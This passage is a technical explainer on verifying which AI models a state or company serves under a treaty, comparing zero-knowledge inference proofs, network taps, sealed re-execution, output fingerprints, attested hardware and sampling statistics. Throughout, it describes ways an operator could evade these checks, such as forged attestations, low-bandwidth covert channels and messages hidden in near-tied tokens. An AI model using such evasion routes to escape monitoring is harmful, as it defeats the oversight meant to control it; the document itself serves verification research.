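FlashProve reveals the architecture, and FlashProve-Next's public profiles still reveal the rough dimensions of a dense model. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treats the architecture as secret data. The developer commits to a machine-readable description of it, and a general checking program reads this description inside the proof. The same program can then check many architectures without revealing which one it is checking. The design is for training, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype would take about three years.

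Proving time can reveal more than a model's size. FlashProve-Next's prover never reads experts that the model didn't use, so its running time may depend on which experts a text activated, which in turn depends on the secret weights. This is another reason to release proofs on a fixed schedule. Song also requires all proofs to have the same size.

Anyone who can see the prompt and the reply can also see their lengths. FlashProve-Next also reveals the number of hidden reasoning tokens, because commercial services already report it to customers. This could be sensitive for a ministry, since long reasoning suggests a hard question. Services also report how much stored text they reused, which could show that somebody had recently sent the same document.

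If the ministry numbered its requests in order, an inspector who made one challenge on Monday and another on Tuesday could subtract the two numbers to find out how many requests it had handled in between. FlashProve-Next uses random request numbers instead.

### When a missing proof reveals something

Suppose a proof allows a rounding error of up to 1 in a hidden sum, and on one prompt the chip is off by 1.3. The honest state then can't prove its reply. The inspector learns that a hidden number went out of bounds on this prompt, which she couldn't have worked out from the prompt and the reply. A simulator without the weights wouldn't know when to fake such a failure, so the system isn't zero-knowledge in the strict sense.

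She could use this by choosing her prompts. Suppose she knows a prompt that causes an overflow in a published model. If the proof fails on the same prompt, the state's secret model may be derived from the published one.

Song shows that if one reply in $2^{20}$ fails for numerical reasons, an observer who sends about a million requests can tell the real system from a simulated one with substantial probability. The observer's chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63%. This is a serious leak for a public service with millions of users. An inspector who makes 5,000 ordinary challenges a year would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure that year, though she could raise that chance by searching for difficult prompts.

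The state couldn't hide a failure by announcing an outage, because the time of the outage would depend on the same hidden number. FlashProve-Next solves this by setting error limits that honest computation can't exceed. Before publishing its commitment, the provider uses the weights to calculate how large every intermediate number could become. If any number might not fit its format, the provider has to reject that configuration before answering any requests. If the GPU software breaks its rounding contract, some honest proofs will fail, but no false proof will pass because of it.

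### Keeping prompts and replies secret

The claim as defined so far makes the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$ public. This is fine if the inspector wrote the prompt herself, although a state that recognised her questions could send them to a declared model and everything else to the undeclared ninth model. To check the ministry's real traffic, she would need proofs about conversations that the state doesn't want a foreign official to read.

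The state could publish commitments to the two texts instead:

$$D_x=\mathrm{Com}(x;r_x),\qquad D_y=\mathrm{Com}(y;r_y).$$

The texts and the random strings $r_x$ and $r_y$ would become part of the hidden data, and the proof would show that the committed reply follows from the committed prompt. The random strings matter even more here than for weights, because a short reply is easy to guess. Hashing a text of 1,024 tokens at four bytes each would add 64 BLAKE3 blocks, which take only about 0.2 milliseconds to prove at Solberg's rate. The proof would also have to cover the token checks that the inspector now does herself, such as the stopping rule.

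FlashProve-Next hides system prompts and reasoning text, but not the user's request or the visible reply. If the state also wanted to hide the lengths of the system prompts and reasoning text, it would have to pad them. In Sable, padding a 4,096-token sequence to 16,384 tokens would make the proof take about 4.3 times as long.

Somebody outside the state's control has to record $D_x$, the commitment to the prompt, when the user sends the message. Otherwise, the state could choose $x$ afterwards and add a hidden instruction to copy the ninth model's reply. The user's device could compute $D_x$ and keep $r_x$, and the service could return $r_y$ with the reply. A suspicious user could then show the inspector the conversation and prove that it was the one on record, without the state's permission.

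## From single outputs to everything a data centre serves

Receipts on users' devices cover only conversations with users outside the state's control. If the ninth model drafts reports for the state's intelligence service, nobody outside the state has a prompt or reply that the inspector could challenge. The state could truthfully prove that a declared model produced every reply she asks about while the ninth model keeps running. To learn anything about replies she has never seen, she needs a complete record of what the data centre serves, and the state must commit to that record before learning which entries she will test.

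### Who keeps the record

The state could keep the record itself. Every evening it would put the commitments to that day's prompts and replies in a Merkle tree and publish the root. The inspector would then draw random positions, and the state would prove that declared models produced the replies there. Once the root is public, the state can't replace an incriminating entry. But it could leave the ninth model's replies out of the tree, and then every check would pass, however many positions the inspector drew.

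Users could catch some omissions by checking that their own receipts are in the tree. For internal services, someone other than the state has to do the recording. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anjay Friedman of RAND discussed how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely so that others can sample them later.

Cankaya, who also showed how to reproduce a GPU's floating-point results exactly, sets out a full design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. It is a working draft that invites criticism, and the system exists only on paper. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, two rival states with the best hackers in the world. The design works as follows:

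1. Guards and inspectors make sure that data can enter or leave a group of servers, with a few hundred AI chips, only through known cables. A model split across these chips exchanges huge amounts of data inside the group. The outside cables carry prompts and replies, along with file transfers and maintenance traffic.
2. A tap, which is a device that copies the data passing through a cable, computes a hash of each group of data packets. It runs no software that an attacker could change, and it can't tell where one conversation ends and the next begins.
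3. The tap sends the hashes out through an optical fibre. A glass splitter divides the light so that the state and the inspector receive the same signal. The state recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
4. The state keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which prompt, reply or file.
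5. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
6. The state feeds these data into an isolated facility inside its own data centre. There, separate computers trusted by the state, the inspector and a third party check the data against the hashes, run the model again, and look it up on a list of approved models, the whitelist.
7. The computers compare their verdicts and release only a minimal result. If they find nothing wrong, this can be just the list of hashes tested.

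The state fails the test if it can't produce the data or if the data don't match the hash. If the model gives a different reply the second time, the state may have lied about which model it ran, but a technical fault could also be the cause, so the two sides have to investigate. If the computers disagree, no result leaves the facility, and the two sides again have to investigate.

The state needs a lot of storage for this. A fleet of 1,000 GPUs that handles 7,700 requests a second, each of 1,024 tokens, produces about 2.7 terabytes of tokens a day at four bytes per token. To estimate the cost of the taps, Cankaya assumes that the cables carry at most a hundred times as much data as the prompts and replies alone, which here would be up to 270 terabytes a day. Nobody has published what share of a data centre's outside traffic comes from AI models, which Cankaya lists as an open question.

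The state might also try to send replies past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, it would take about 50 years to send in a 200-gigabyte model. But a token from a vocabulary of 152,064 takes only about 17 bits, so the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens a second. That is about five million a day, which is very few for a public chatbot but plenty for a small office using a secret model.

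### From a declared list to a whitelist

The state's eight models are on a list because the state declared them. Under Cankaya's example of a treaty, states would also commit to every saved version of a model during and after training, and a model would need approval before anyone could use it, even inside the company that made it. Approval might require passing an agreed set of tests. The root $R$ would then represent only the approved models, and the proof wouldn't change.

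Cankaya wants the whitelist to cover scaffolds too, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, so each entry would have to include a commitment to this software. Cankaya notes that deciding which systems belong on the list takes judgement, although checking whether a system is on it is mechanical.

### Why zero-knowledge proofs are the second choice

Cankaya calls the isolated facility "tentative plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs "tentative plan B", to be adopted if they mature. Proofs come second mainly because of the computing time they need, but also because they use integer arithmetic and most of them reveal the model's architecture. Cankaya also wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using technology others have already tested.

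The facility has a serious weakness of its own, because the inspector's computers handle the state's weights and its users' conversations in readable form. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. One of the inspector's computers could be programmed to leak a bit by giving a wrong verdict, since the inspector would notice that no result came out. With zero-knowledge proofs, none of the inspector's equipment would handle the data.

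Proofs would replace only steps 6 and 7, however. The inspector would still need the guards, the cables and the taps, and the proof would have to connect the tap's hash to the conversation. If $T$ is the recorded traffic and $h$ is its hash, the relation needs two more conditions:

$$h = \mathrm{Hash}(T), \qquad (x, y) = \mathrm{Parse}(T).$$

$\mathrm{Parse}$ is the program that reassembles the packets and extracts the prompt and the reply. The proof would hide $T$, $x$ and $y$, and the inspector would see only $h$. At Solberg's rate for BLAKE3, hashing a megabyte of traffic inside the proof would take about 0.04 seconds and a gigabyte about 44 seconds, so the tap should hash the traffic in small pieces. Cankaya does not specify the size of the pieces. If the cable carried encrypted traffic, the proof would also have to cover the decryption.

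Traffic that isn't a conversation is harder to verify. If the state labels the ninth model's replies as log files in its manifest, an inspector who tests only the entries labelled as replies will never find them. She therefore has to draw from all the hashes, and the state has to explain whatever she draws. It can use an inference proof to account for a reply, but not for a log file or a technician's remote session. Cankaya would like everything that leaves the servers to follow from what went in and what the servers did, and asks engineers how feasible that is.

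Plan A also allows checks that this proof doesn't. Cankaya regards the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, as the hardest violation to detect. Under Plan A, the isolated facility could run a program that reads the reply and looks for signs of such use. A proof that model 5 wrote the reply doesn't show the reply's purpose, so the state would also have to prove the screening program's result, and that program might itself be a large language model.

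### How many replies to test

Suppose a share $f$ of all replies comes from undeclared models. A randomly chosen reply comes from a declared model with probability $1-f$, so $k$ random tests all miss the undeclared ones with probability $(1-f)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

The inspector needs at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-f)$ tests for a 95% chance of detection. The table shows how long FlashProve would take to make the proofs on one H100, assuming 1,024 tokens per test and the 110 tokens per second that Help Net Security reports.

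| Share from undeclared models | Tests for a 95% chance | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3.2 days |

These times assume that the state proves requests in batches of 24. Proving them separately would take 58.8 seconds per request, so 299 tests would take nearly five hours and 2,995 about two days. The inspector could check 2,995 proofs in about 17 and a half hours on a single processor thread.

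The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many replies the state serves. Cankaya uses this to estimate what zkLLM could do for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. With 100 more GPUs making proofs, the inspector could test about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If all of them passed, she could say with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. With FlashProve, a single H100 could make about 9,300 proofs a day, enough for a limit of 0.032%, although each proof would cover half as many tokens.

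Cankaya also gives figures for a model a hundred times larger, but these look optimistic. Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of the model's size, so each proof takes only ten times as long. If the time grew in proportion to size, the same GPUs would make a tenth as many proofs, and the limit would be ten times higher.

#### A small share can be a large number

The fleet of 1,000 GPUs answers about 665 million requests a day, and 0.1% of that would be 665,000 replies. A secret model that helps design weapons might write only 1,000 replies a day. The inspector would need to run about two million tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them on the same day, and those tests would keep 215 H100s busy around the clock.

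But she can keep testing every day. If she makes 2,995 tests a day and the secret model keeps writing 1,000 replies a day, she has an 81% chance of catching at least one of those replies within a year. Cankaya's draft relies on this kind of deterrence, which it takes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A state that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time, so it is likely to give up once the chance of discovery, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain.

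#### When a test can miss or raise a false alarm

The formula assumes that a test always fails when the ninth model wrote the reply. If it fails only with probability $d$, the chance of catching the state falls to

$$P = 1-(1-fd)^k.$$

If the ninth model and a declared model choose the same token 90% of the time, $d$ is only 0.1 with FlashProve's default single-token proof. Finding a 1% share then takes 2,995 tests instead of 299. Testing whole replies brings $d$ close to 1 when the replies are long and the rule for each token is strict.

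Honest replies must also pass almost every time. If one honest reply in 1,000 failed, 2,995 tests would produce about three failures. The inspector would expect the same number if every honest reply passed and 0.1% of the replies came from an undeclared model. Exact proofs are therefore useless for sampling a service that runs in floating point.

A failed test doesn't show whether the cause was a malfunction or cheating. Cankaya worries that cheaters will have nothing to fear if states dismiss failures as malfunctions, but that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every bug as a violation. The parties would have to measure the usual rate of false alarms before the treaty came into force. They could also agree in advance on a series of responses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes responses ranging from a request for clarification,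 through focused investigations and more intrusive checks, to a temporary shutdown of the computers concerned and partial penalties.

#### When spot checks would work

On these figures, proving speed may not be the main obstacle to spot checks. A state could support a useful inspection programme with one or two GPUs if three conditions hold.

First, the record has to be complete, since the percentages apply only to the traffic from which the inspector draws. Second, conversations have to fit within the 1,024 tokens that FlashProve can prove. If the inspector left longer ones out of her sample, the state could use an undeclared model for them. If 40% of requests were too long, for example, up to 40% of replies could come from undeclared models, even if she tested thousands of the others and found no violations. Third, the state has to serve a model whose replies it can prove, such as an integer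 version.

### What verification proposals say about inference

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, describe what states would have to check to verify a treaty on large-scale AI. They divide the task into four parts, and zero-knowledge proofs of inference would help with two of them:

| What states have to check | What proofs of inference could add |
|---|---|
| Declared computations took place as declared | Evidence that a sampled reply came from a committed model |
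| Declared computations follow the rules | Evidence that the model is on the approved list |
| Declared data centres run nothing else | Nothing |
| There are no undeclared data centres | Nothing |

A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If sampling would expose an undeclared model in a declared data centre with 95% probability, but the inspector has only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre. The inspector's overall chance of catching the state is then about 30%, and better proofs would not raise it.

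For the third part, Baker and colleagues suggest network taps like Cankaya's, security features built into the chips, or sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The inspector could use the sensor readings to estimate how much the chips had computed and compare this with what the declared work should have needed. Because the estimate has a margin of error, a small undeclared service could go undetected.

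Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare several ways to find every running copy of a model and keep it under supervision:

- **Keep the weights in a few monitored places.** If they can't leave these data centres, all of the model's replies must come from there. Scher and Thiergart find this the most promising option and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. The security would have to stop the state's own staff from copying the weights.
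- **Encrypt the weights** so that only certain chips can read them. These chips may not be secure enough.
- **Run one small part of the model centrally**, such as a single layer, so that no copy can work without contacting a monitored site. They call this idea speculative, because the state must not be able to rebuild the missing part.
- **Restrict nearly all AI chips in the world** to approved models. This would take an estimated two to six years and would probably fail for models that run on consumer hardware.

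If the weights of the eight declared models were kept at only a few sites, the inspector could tap every cable there and get a nearly complete record of what these models write. The state could still train a ninth model somewhere else and never bring it to a monitored site. To rule that out, the inspector has to know where the state's AI chips are.

### Undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. These may be hard to find, and a state could spread its computing over many small sites, but AI chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory or in existing data centres, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that none disappear. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from production to destruction.

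New chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a signal to the chip and measure how long the answer took, which limits how far away the chip can be. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

The checks are weakest at small sites. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because checking smaller projects would intrude on ordinary computer users. Running a model takes far fewer chips. Anthropic served Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s in its speed comparison, so an undeclared ninth model of that size would need less than a hundredth as many chips as the smallest project these checks are meant to find.

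Baker and colleagues think that taps and security features on the chips might reveal such small deployments, but these work only on chips the inspector knows about. If eight chips went missing before she made her first count, no tap would record them. Whistleblowers and interviews might help, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could set up both within a year. But an operation of this size needs so few people that nobody may be willing to talk.

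An inspector can therefore support a claim about large services much better than a claim about every reply. With good taps, tracked chips and a few thousand proofs, she could be fairly confident that the chatbots used by millions of citizens run on declared models. She would have much less reason to believe that no office in the state runs an undeclared one.

### What regulators could ask for

A national regulator has an easier task than a foreign inspector. According to Enter.co, a regulator that required firms to serve only approved models, as Anthropic suggests, would not have to see the weights or the hardware. That is true for checking the proof for a single reply, but the requirement covers all of a firm's replies.

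Customers of a public chatbot can supply much of the missing record because they hold their own prompts and replies. The regulator could ask randomly chosen customers for a conversation and then demand a proof from the firm. If the firm can't predict which conversations the regulator will request, the sampling arithmetic applies without any taps. The firm would need to have committed to its models, prompts and sampling settings beforehand. Ticong reports that Anthropic hasn't yet announced any plan to build FlashProve into its commercial Claude services.

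This method doesn't cover models that a firm uses only internally, though Cankaya's example treaty would. For those models, the regulator is in the same position as the foreign inspector, except that it may have the legal power to enter the building, seize records and question staff.

Proofs would be most useful where whoever wants the assurance already holds every reply. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement in which one state promises others access to a particular model. A state with this access could record all its replies and demand proofs for a random sample. It would need no taps or guards in the other state's data centres, because it only wants to know which model produced its own replies.

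## Re-execution, attested hardware and other ways to check a running model

An inspector who could run the declared models herself wouldn't need a proof. Rerunning them would also take much less work, since Sable takes about 140 times as long to prove a prompt as a busy server takes to process it. But whoever reruns the models needs their weights. Every alternative to zero-knowledge proofs has to deal with that need, and most require one side to trust a machine that the other side built or controls.

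### Running the model again

The checker already has the finished reply, so it can run the model over the prompt and reply in one pass instead of generating the reply token by token. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about 1% of the computation of the original inference. The saving is smaller on a busy server. At Solberg's rates for 32 simultaneous users, serving a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply takes about 1.4 seconds of GPU time, and checking it takes about 0.5 seconds, or 36% as much.

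For an exact match, the checker has to reproduce the original rounding. This requires the exact weights, in the compressed form that the service loads, and a record of the conditions that Cankaya found to determine the rounding, such as the chip type and the batch size at each step. The state can store a hash of one late result, such as the last layer's vector for the last token, instead of every intermediate number, because a change almost anywhere earlier in the computation would alter that result. The check then shows only whether the hashes match. It can also expose requests that the state left out of its records, since adding requests to a batch often changes the last digits of the other requests' results.

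If the inspector tests 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, she has a 96% chance of finding a violation when 0.1% of the records are false. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the raw arithmetic for these tests would occupy about three large server processors, without any GPUs. Emulating a GPU's rounding multiplies the work by at least ten, so she would need 30 or more. A side without its own GPU industry could therefore do the check on processors it trusts. So far the emulator reproduces only Nvidia chips and dense models. When Cankaya reran mixture-of-experts models on the same GPUs, the results were identical except for one model, which differed because of its compressed number format.

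In Cankaya's sealed facility, the inspector's computer holds the weights while a test runs. She has to trust that computer, the random selection of tests and the record of the traffic. The state has to trust that no data leaves the facility through her computer or stored on it. A computer that leaked one bit per test through false verdicts would need over a million years to export a 200-gigabyte model at 3,000 tests a day, but it could reveal a short secret from a conversation. The weights are at greater risk if the inspector can take her equipment home, so the state would probably insist on destroying it.

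### Checks that tolerate rounding

If the state hasn't recorded its batch sizes, or the checker uses a different GPU, the results won't match exactly. The checker then has to decide whether a difference is small enough to come from rounding.

*TOPLOC* checks a model by comparing fingerprints of its computation. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last hidden layer and encodes their positions and values as a 258-byte polynomial. The checker runs the model over the same text and compares its numbers with the fingerprint. Large numbers work best because rounding disturbs them least. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 test replies, 99.5% of these numbers had the same exponent (the power of two that sets a number's rough size) in both runs.

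For a 70-billion-parameter model, storing the last layer's full output for 100,000 texts of 4,096 tokens would take 6.7 terabytes, while the fingerprints would take about 3.3 gigabytes. In tests with three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when provider and checker used different GPUs. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained partly on text generated by computers its developers didn't control. The developers used the fingerprints to check that text up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated it.

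However, *DiFR* points out that such fingerprints show only that a model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. This is a serious gap for the inspector, because the state could let the ninth model write the reply, run model 5 over the finished text, and send the fingerprint from that second run, which would match perfectly.

*DiFR* therefore checks the choice of each token. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The seed fixes these numbers, so the checker can repeat the draw. Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the seed supplies 1.2, 0.1 and −0.3. The totals are 7.2, 7.1 and 5.7, so the model should pick the first token. If the provider's reply has the second token, its total is 0.1 below the highest, a gap that rounding might explain. If it has the third, the gap is 1.5,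 and rounding is a much less likely explanation. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs on hardware it trusts.

With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the checker. When the provider secretly compressed the model to four bits, a random batch of 300 tokens from the compressed model looked worse than a random honest batch more than 999 times in 1,000. A second version of the method adds a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens, but like *TOPLOC* it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

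Substituting a ninth model should be easier to detect than compression, because it changes far more tokens. Detection gets weaker when the checker has to allow for several kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mix of A100 and H200 GPUs, a slightly raised sampling temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common) was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. An alarm doesn't prove fraud, because a bug can also cause one. *DiFR* describes a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens.

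Unless re-execution is exact, the state can still choose between tokens that are nearly tied. If 2% of positions allow two or three tokens, it can make about 20 such choices in a 1,000-token reply, enough to hide a message of roughly 20 to 30 bits.

Both methods require the checker to have the weights, so they suit customers of a company that serves an open model. For secret models, the checks would have to run inside a sealed facility. They could replace exact matching there if the state's records were incomplete.

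### Hardware that reports what it is running

Attested hardware moves the check into the server itself. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes an early design for protecting the company's weights and its users' conversations:

1. While the server starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software before it runs.
2. The chip signs a report of the combined hash.
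3. A separate key server compares the report with the approved value, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights.
4. A small trusted program decrypts the weights and prompts, passes them to the AI chip, and encrypts the reply. The rest of the server never sees them in readable form.

A state could adapt this to its declared list. The trusted program would compute the commitment to the loaded weights, check its Merkle path to the root $R$, and sign each prompt and reply together with $R$. It wouldn't have to reveal which of the eight models was running. It could sign replies of any length, generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. It would sign while the model was running, so the state couldn't use the ninth model to write a reply and then use model 5 to produce the evidence.

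The inspector would have to examine the trusted program and know its correct hash. In Anthropic's design, several of the company's own engineers review the code, which doesn't help an inspector who suspects the operator.

The work per reply should be small compared with producing a proof, since it is mainly encryption and signatures. But Anthropic gives no measured slowdown and says that not all AI chips fully support the necessary features. Until they do, the company relies on its data-centre providers for physical security, whereas the inspector's provider is the state she is checking.

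#### When one side makes the chips

A signed report is only as reliable as the secret key used to sign it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, users of attested hardware have to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and how they manage the keys. This is a problem between rival states, because whichever side makes the chips, the other has to trust its rival.

If the inspected state's companies make the attesting chips, the state could order a company to hand over a signing key, then use it to sign a report that a server is running model 5 when it is running model 9. The inspector would see a valid signature. If the chips come from the inspector's side, she can trust the manufacturer more, but the state may fear a hidden channel that sends its weights abroad. The state also has the chips in its own buildings and can take as long as it likes to extract a key. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes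 the protection against skilled physical attacks as limited and suggests enclosures that at least record tampering.

Open chip designs would let both sides look for weaknesses, though each would still have to check that the factory built the chip as designed. Using chips from two rival manufacturers in one server would help only if both chips had to approve every reply and neither side could extract the other's key.

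### Two servers, one of them honest

If two servers run the same declared model on the same prompt but return different replies, a referee can find out which server is wrong without running the model, as *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* explains.

Each server lists all the intermediate numbers in a fixed order, attaches to each a hash of everything before it, and commits to the list. The referee asks both servers for the middle entry. If the entries match, the first disagreement is in the second half. If they differ, it is at that entry or earlier. The referee keeps halving the range until it finds the single step where both servers started from the same numbers but got different results. The servers then open the weights for that step, and the referee computes it.

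Anchuri and colleagues tested their main protocol on Llama-2-7B, and the model's record in that test has about 50 million numbers. For a record of that size, the referee would need about 26 rounds of halving, and the last step would take a few thousand multiplications.

The method works only if at least one server reports its results honestly, and both servers need the weights. If the state runs both, it can make them return the same false result, and no dispute arises. The second server must therefore be run by a party that the inspector trusts and that the state trusts with its model. A neutral country might be suitable, if the two sides could agree on one. Both servers must also produce identical numbers, or the referee will be judging a harmless rounding difference. They would need integer arithmetic or the records that exact re-execution requires.

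### Opening a few numbers from the computation

The main method Anchuri and colleagues propose needs only one server, which commits to a run of the model and then opens parts of it along random paths. The client picks one of the numbers in the output layer at random, and the server opens it along with the weights and earlier numbers that produced it. The client checks that calculation, picks one of the earlier numbers at random, and repeats the process until it reaches the prompt.

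On a machine with one RTX 3090 GPU, committing to a Llama-2-7B run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking the opened path took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference, about 67,000 times as long as the commitment. The sampled proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

The two measurements relate to very different guarantees. The formal argument for sampled openings covers a server that runs a substantially different model and honestly commits to that model's numbers. Such a run differs from the declared one in so many places that a random path should reveal it. In the experiments, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differed measurably on every path tested. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records by optimisation. One attack swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the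 model's internal numbers to fit. Every forgery attempt left detectable differences.

A state that wants to falsify a single token can more easily run model 5 honestly and change only that token's final score. With Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary, a random path would have a 1 in 152,064 chance of starting at the false score. The client could always start at the chosen token, but the state could then make its change in an earlier layer. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if the server changes one of the $N$ numbers in a layer, a single path finds the change with probability at most $1/N$. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, a 50% chance of detection would require about 2,800 paths and nearly 10 gigabytes of openings. Security against arbitrary cheating by a language-model server remains an open problem.

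About half of each 3.4-megabyte proof is weights and the data that tie them to the commitment. Llama-2-7B is about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so some 8,000 proofs would disclose as much data as the whole model contains, though with many repeats. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the opened path in zero knowledge, which would hide the weights and take less work than proving the whole run, but wouldn't make a false number outside the path any easier to find.

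*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that uses hidden test tokens. The user encrypts the prompt so that the provider can run the model without reading it, hides three test tokens at random places, and compares their scores with those the right model gives. Rounding in an honest run changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total, while even one step of further training changed them by at least 471. A separate version of the protocol, which adds noise, is about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge system on one pass through Llama-2-7B. The method with test tokens assumes public weights, and a trusted party has to calculate the right scores beforehand. It covers only prompts that the inspector sends herself, so it wouldn't help her check the ministry's traffic.

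### The case for each approach

Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs can argue that no other method lets the state keep its weights secret from everyone else without requiring the inspector to trust any chip in the building. If the chip is faulty or the operator is dishonest, the proof fails. Sampled openings don't require trusted chips either, but they disclose weights. However, today's provers cover too little of a real service. A ministry whose chatbot uses long documents and floating-point arithmetic would have to change the service before it could prove anything with FlashProve. A treaty that depended on proofs would still need trusted equipment to record the traffic.

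One argument for sealed re-execution is that it takes far less computation than proving. If FlashProve could handle 6,000-token sequences, proving Cankaya's daily sample of 3,200 would keep about 12 H100s busy around the clock, even if attention added no time. Going by the overhead that Anthropic measured for FlashProve, rerunning the sample would take three to four GPU-hours. The facility could also check the model as people actually use it, including with long prompts, and most of the necessary software exists. However, the state would have to let a rival's computer read its most valuable models. A leak would be worse for the state than the delay caused by a slow proof system, because it could not take the weights back. Nobody has yet built such a facility and shown that it would prevent leaks.

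Companies already sell attested hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips have the necessary features, and Wang and colleagues mention a cloud platform, Phala Network, that runs ordinary AI applications on GPUs protected this way. Attested hardware could cover every reply instead of a sample. It hasn't yet been used at scale for the largest models, because current versions are generally unsuitable for weights of several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The main objection, which would remain even if that changed, is that the suspect owns the building where the hardware runs. The workshop report considers attestations from inside a hostile state's data centre probably insufficient on their own. They look much more useful for a national regulator checking a company that doesn't make its own chips.

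| Method | Work to check a reply | Who holds the weights | Whom the inspector must trust | Whom the state must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72–94 times the time to read the text (FlashProve) | The state | The writers of her verifier | The writers of its prover |
| Sealed re-execution | One pass over the text | The state, and the facility's computers during a test | The builders of her own computer, and the facility's guards | The facility's guards, who must keep the weights inside |
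| Statistical re-execution | One pass over the text | The state and the checker | The checker | The checker, with its weights |
| Attested hardware | Encryption and a signature | The state | The chip maker, and whoever guards the chips | The chip maker |
| Two servers | A second run, and a short search if they disagree | Both servers | At least one server's operator | The other server's operator, with its weights |
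| Sampled openings | Milliseconds | The state, but each proof discloses some | The state, not to forge a few numbers | The inspector, not to collect openings |

### Combining the methods

Attested hardware for all traffic would work well with proofs for a random sample. The attested program would record every prompt, reply and seed as it served them, so the state couldn't choose them afterwards. A state that had extracted a signing key could still attach false reports to the ninth model's replies, but it would have to prove that some of those replies came from a declared model, and the proofs wouldn't depend on the chip. The servers would have to run the integer version of the model, or replies from a declared model would fail the proof check. Neither check would detect a ninth model running on chips outside the system.

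The parties could also reserve proofs for cases where re-execution is too intrusive. The sealed facility might check six of the eight models, while the state proved replies from the two it considered most sensitive. Only those two would require the extra computation, but the inspector would learn which replies came from that pair.

Wang and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to settle disputes. The server commits to its intermediate results, and several checkers rerun randomly chosen parts. A checker that finds a mismatch can publish evidence of it and, if necessary, demand a zero-knowledge proof. The system needs only one honest checker. Because checkers usually find nothing wrong, a lazy one might report no mismatch without rerunning anything, so each must also produce some of the numbers it should have calculated.

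The search between two servers could serve the same purpose in the sealed facility. If the state's computer and the inspector's computer disagreed about a reply, a third computer could find the first step at which their results differed and work out which was right, without the weights for that step leaving the building. The two sides would then know whose machine to examine before accusing each other of cheating.
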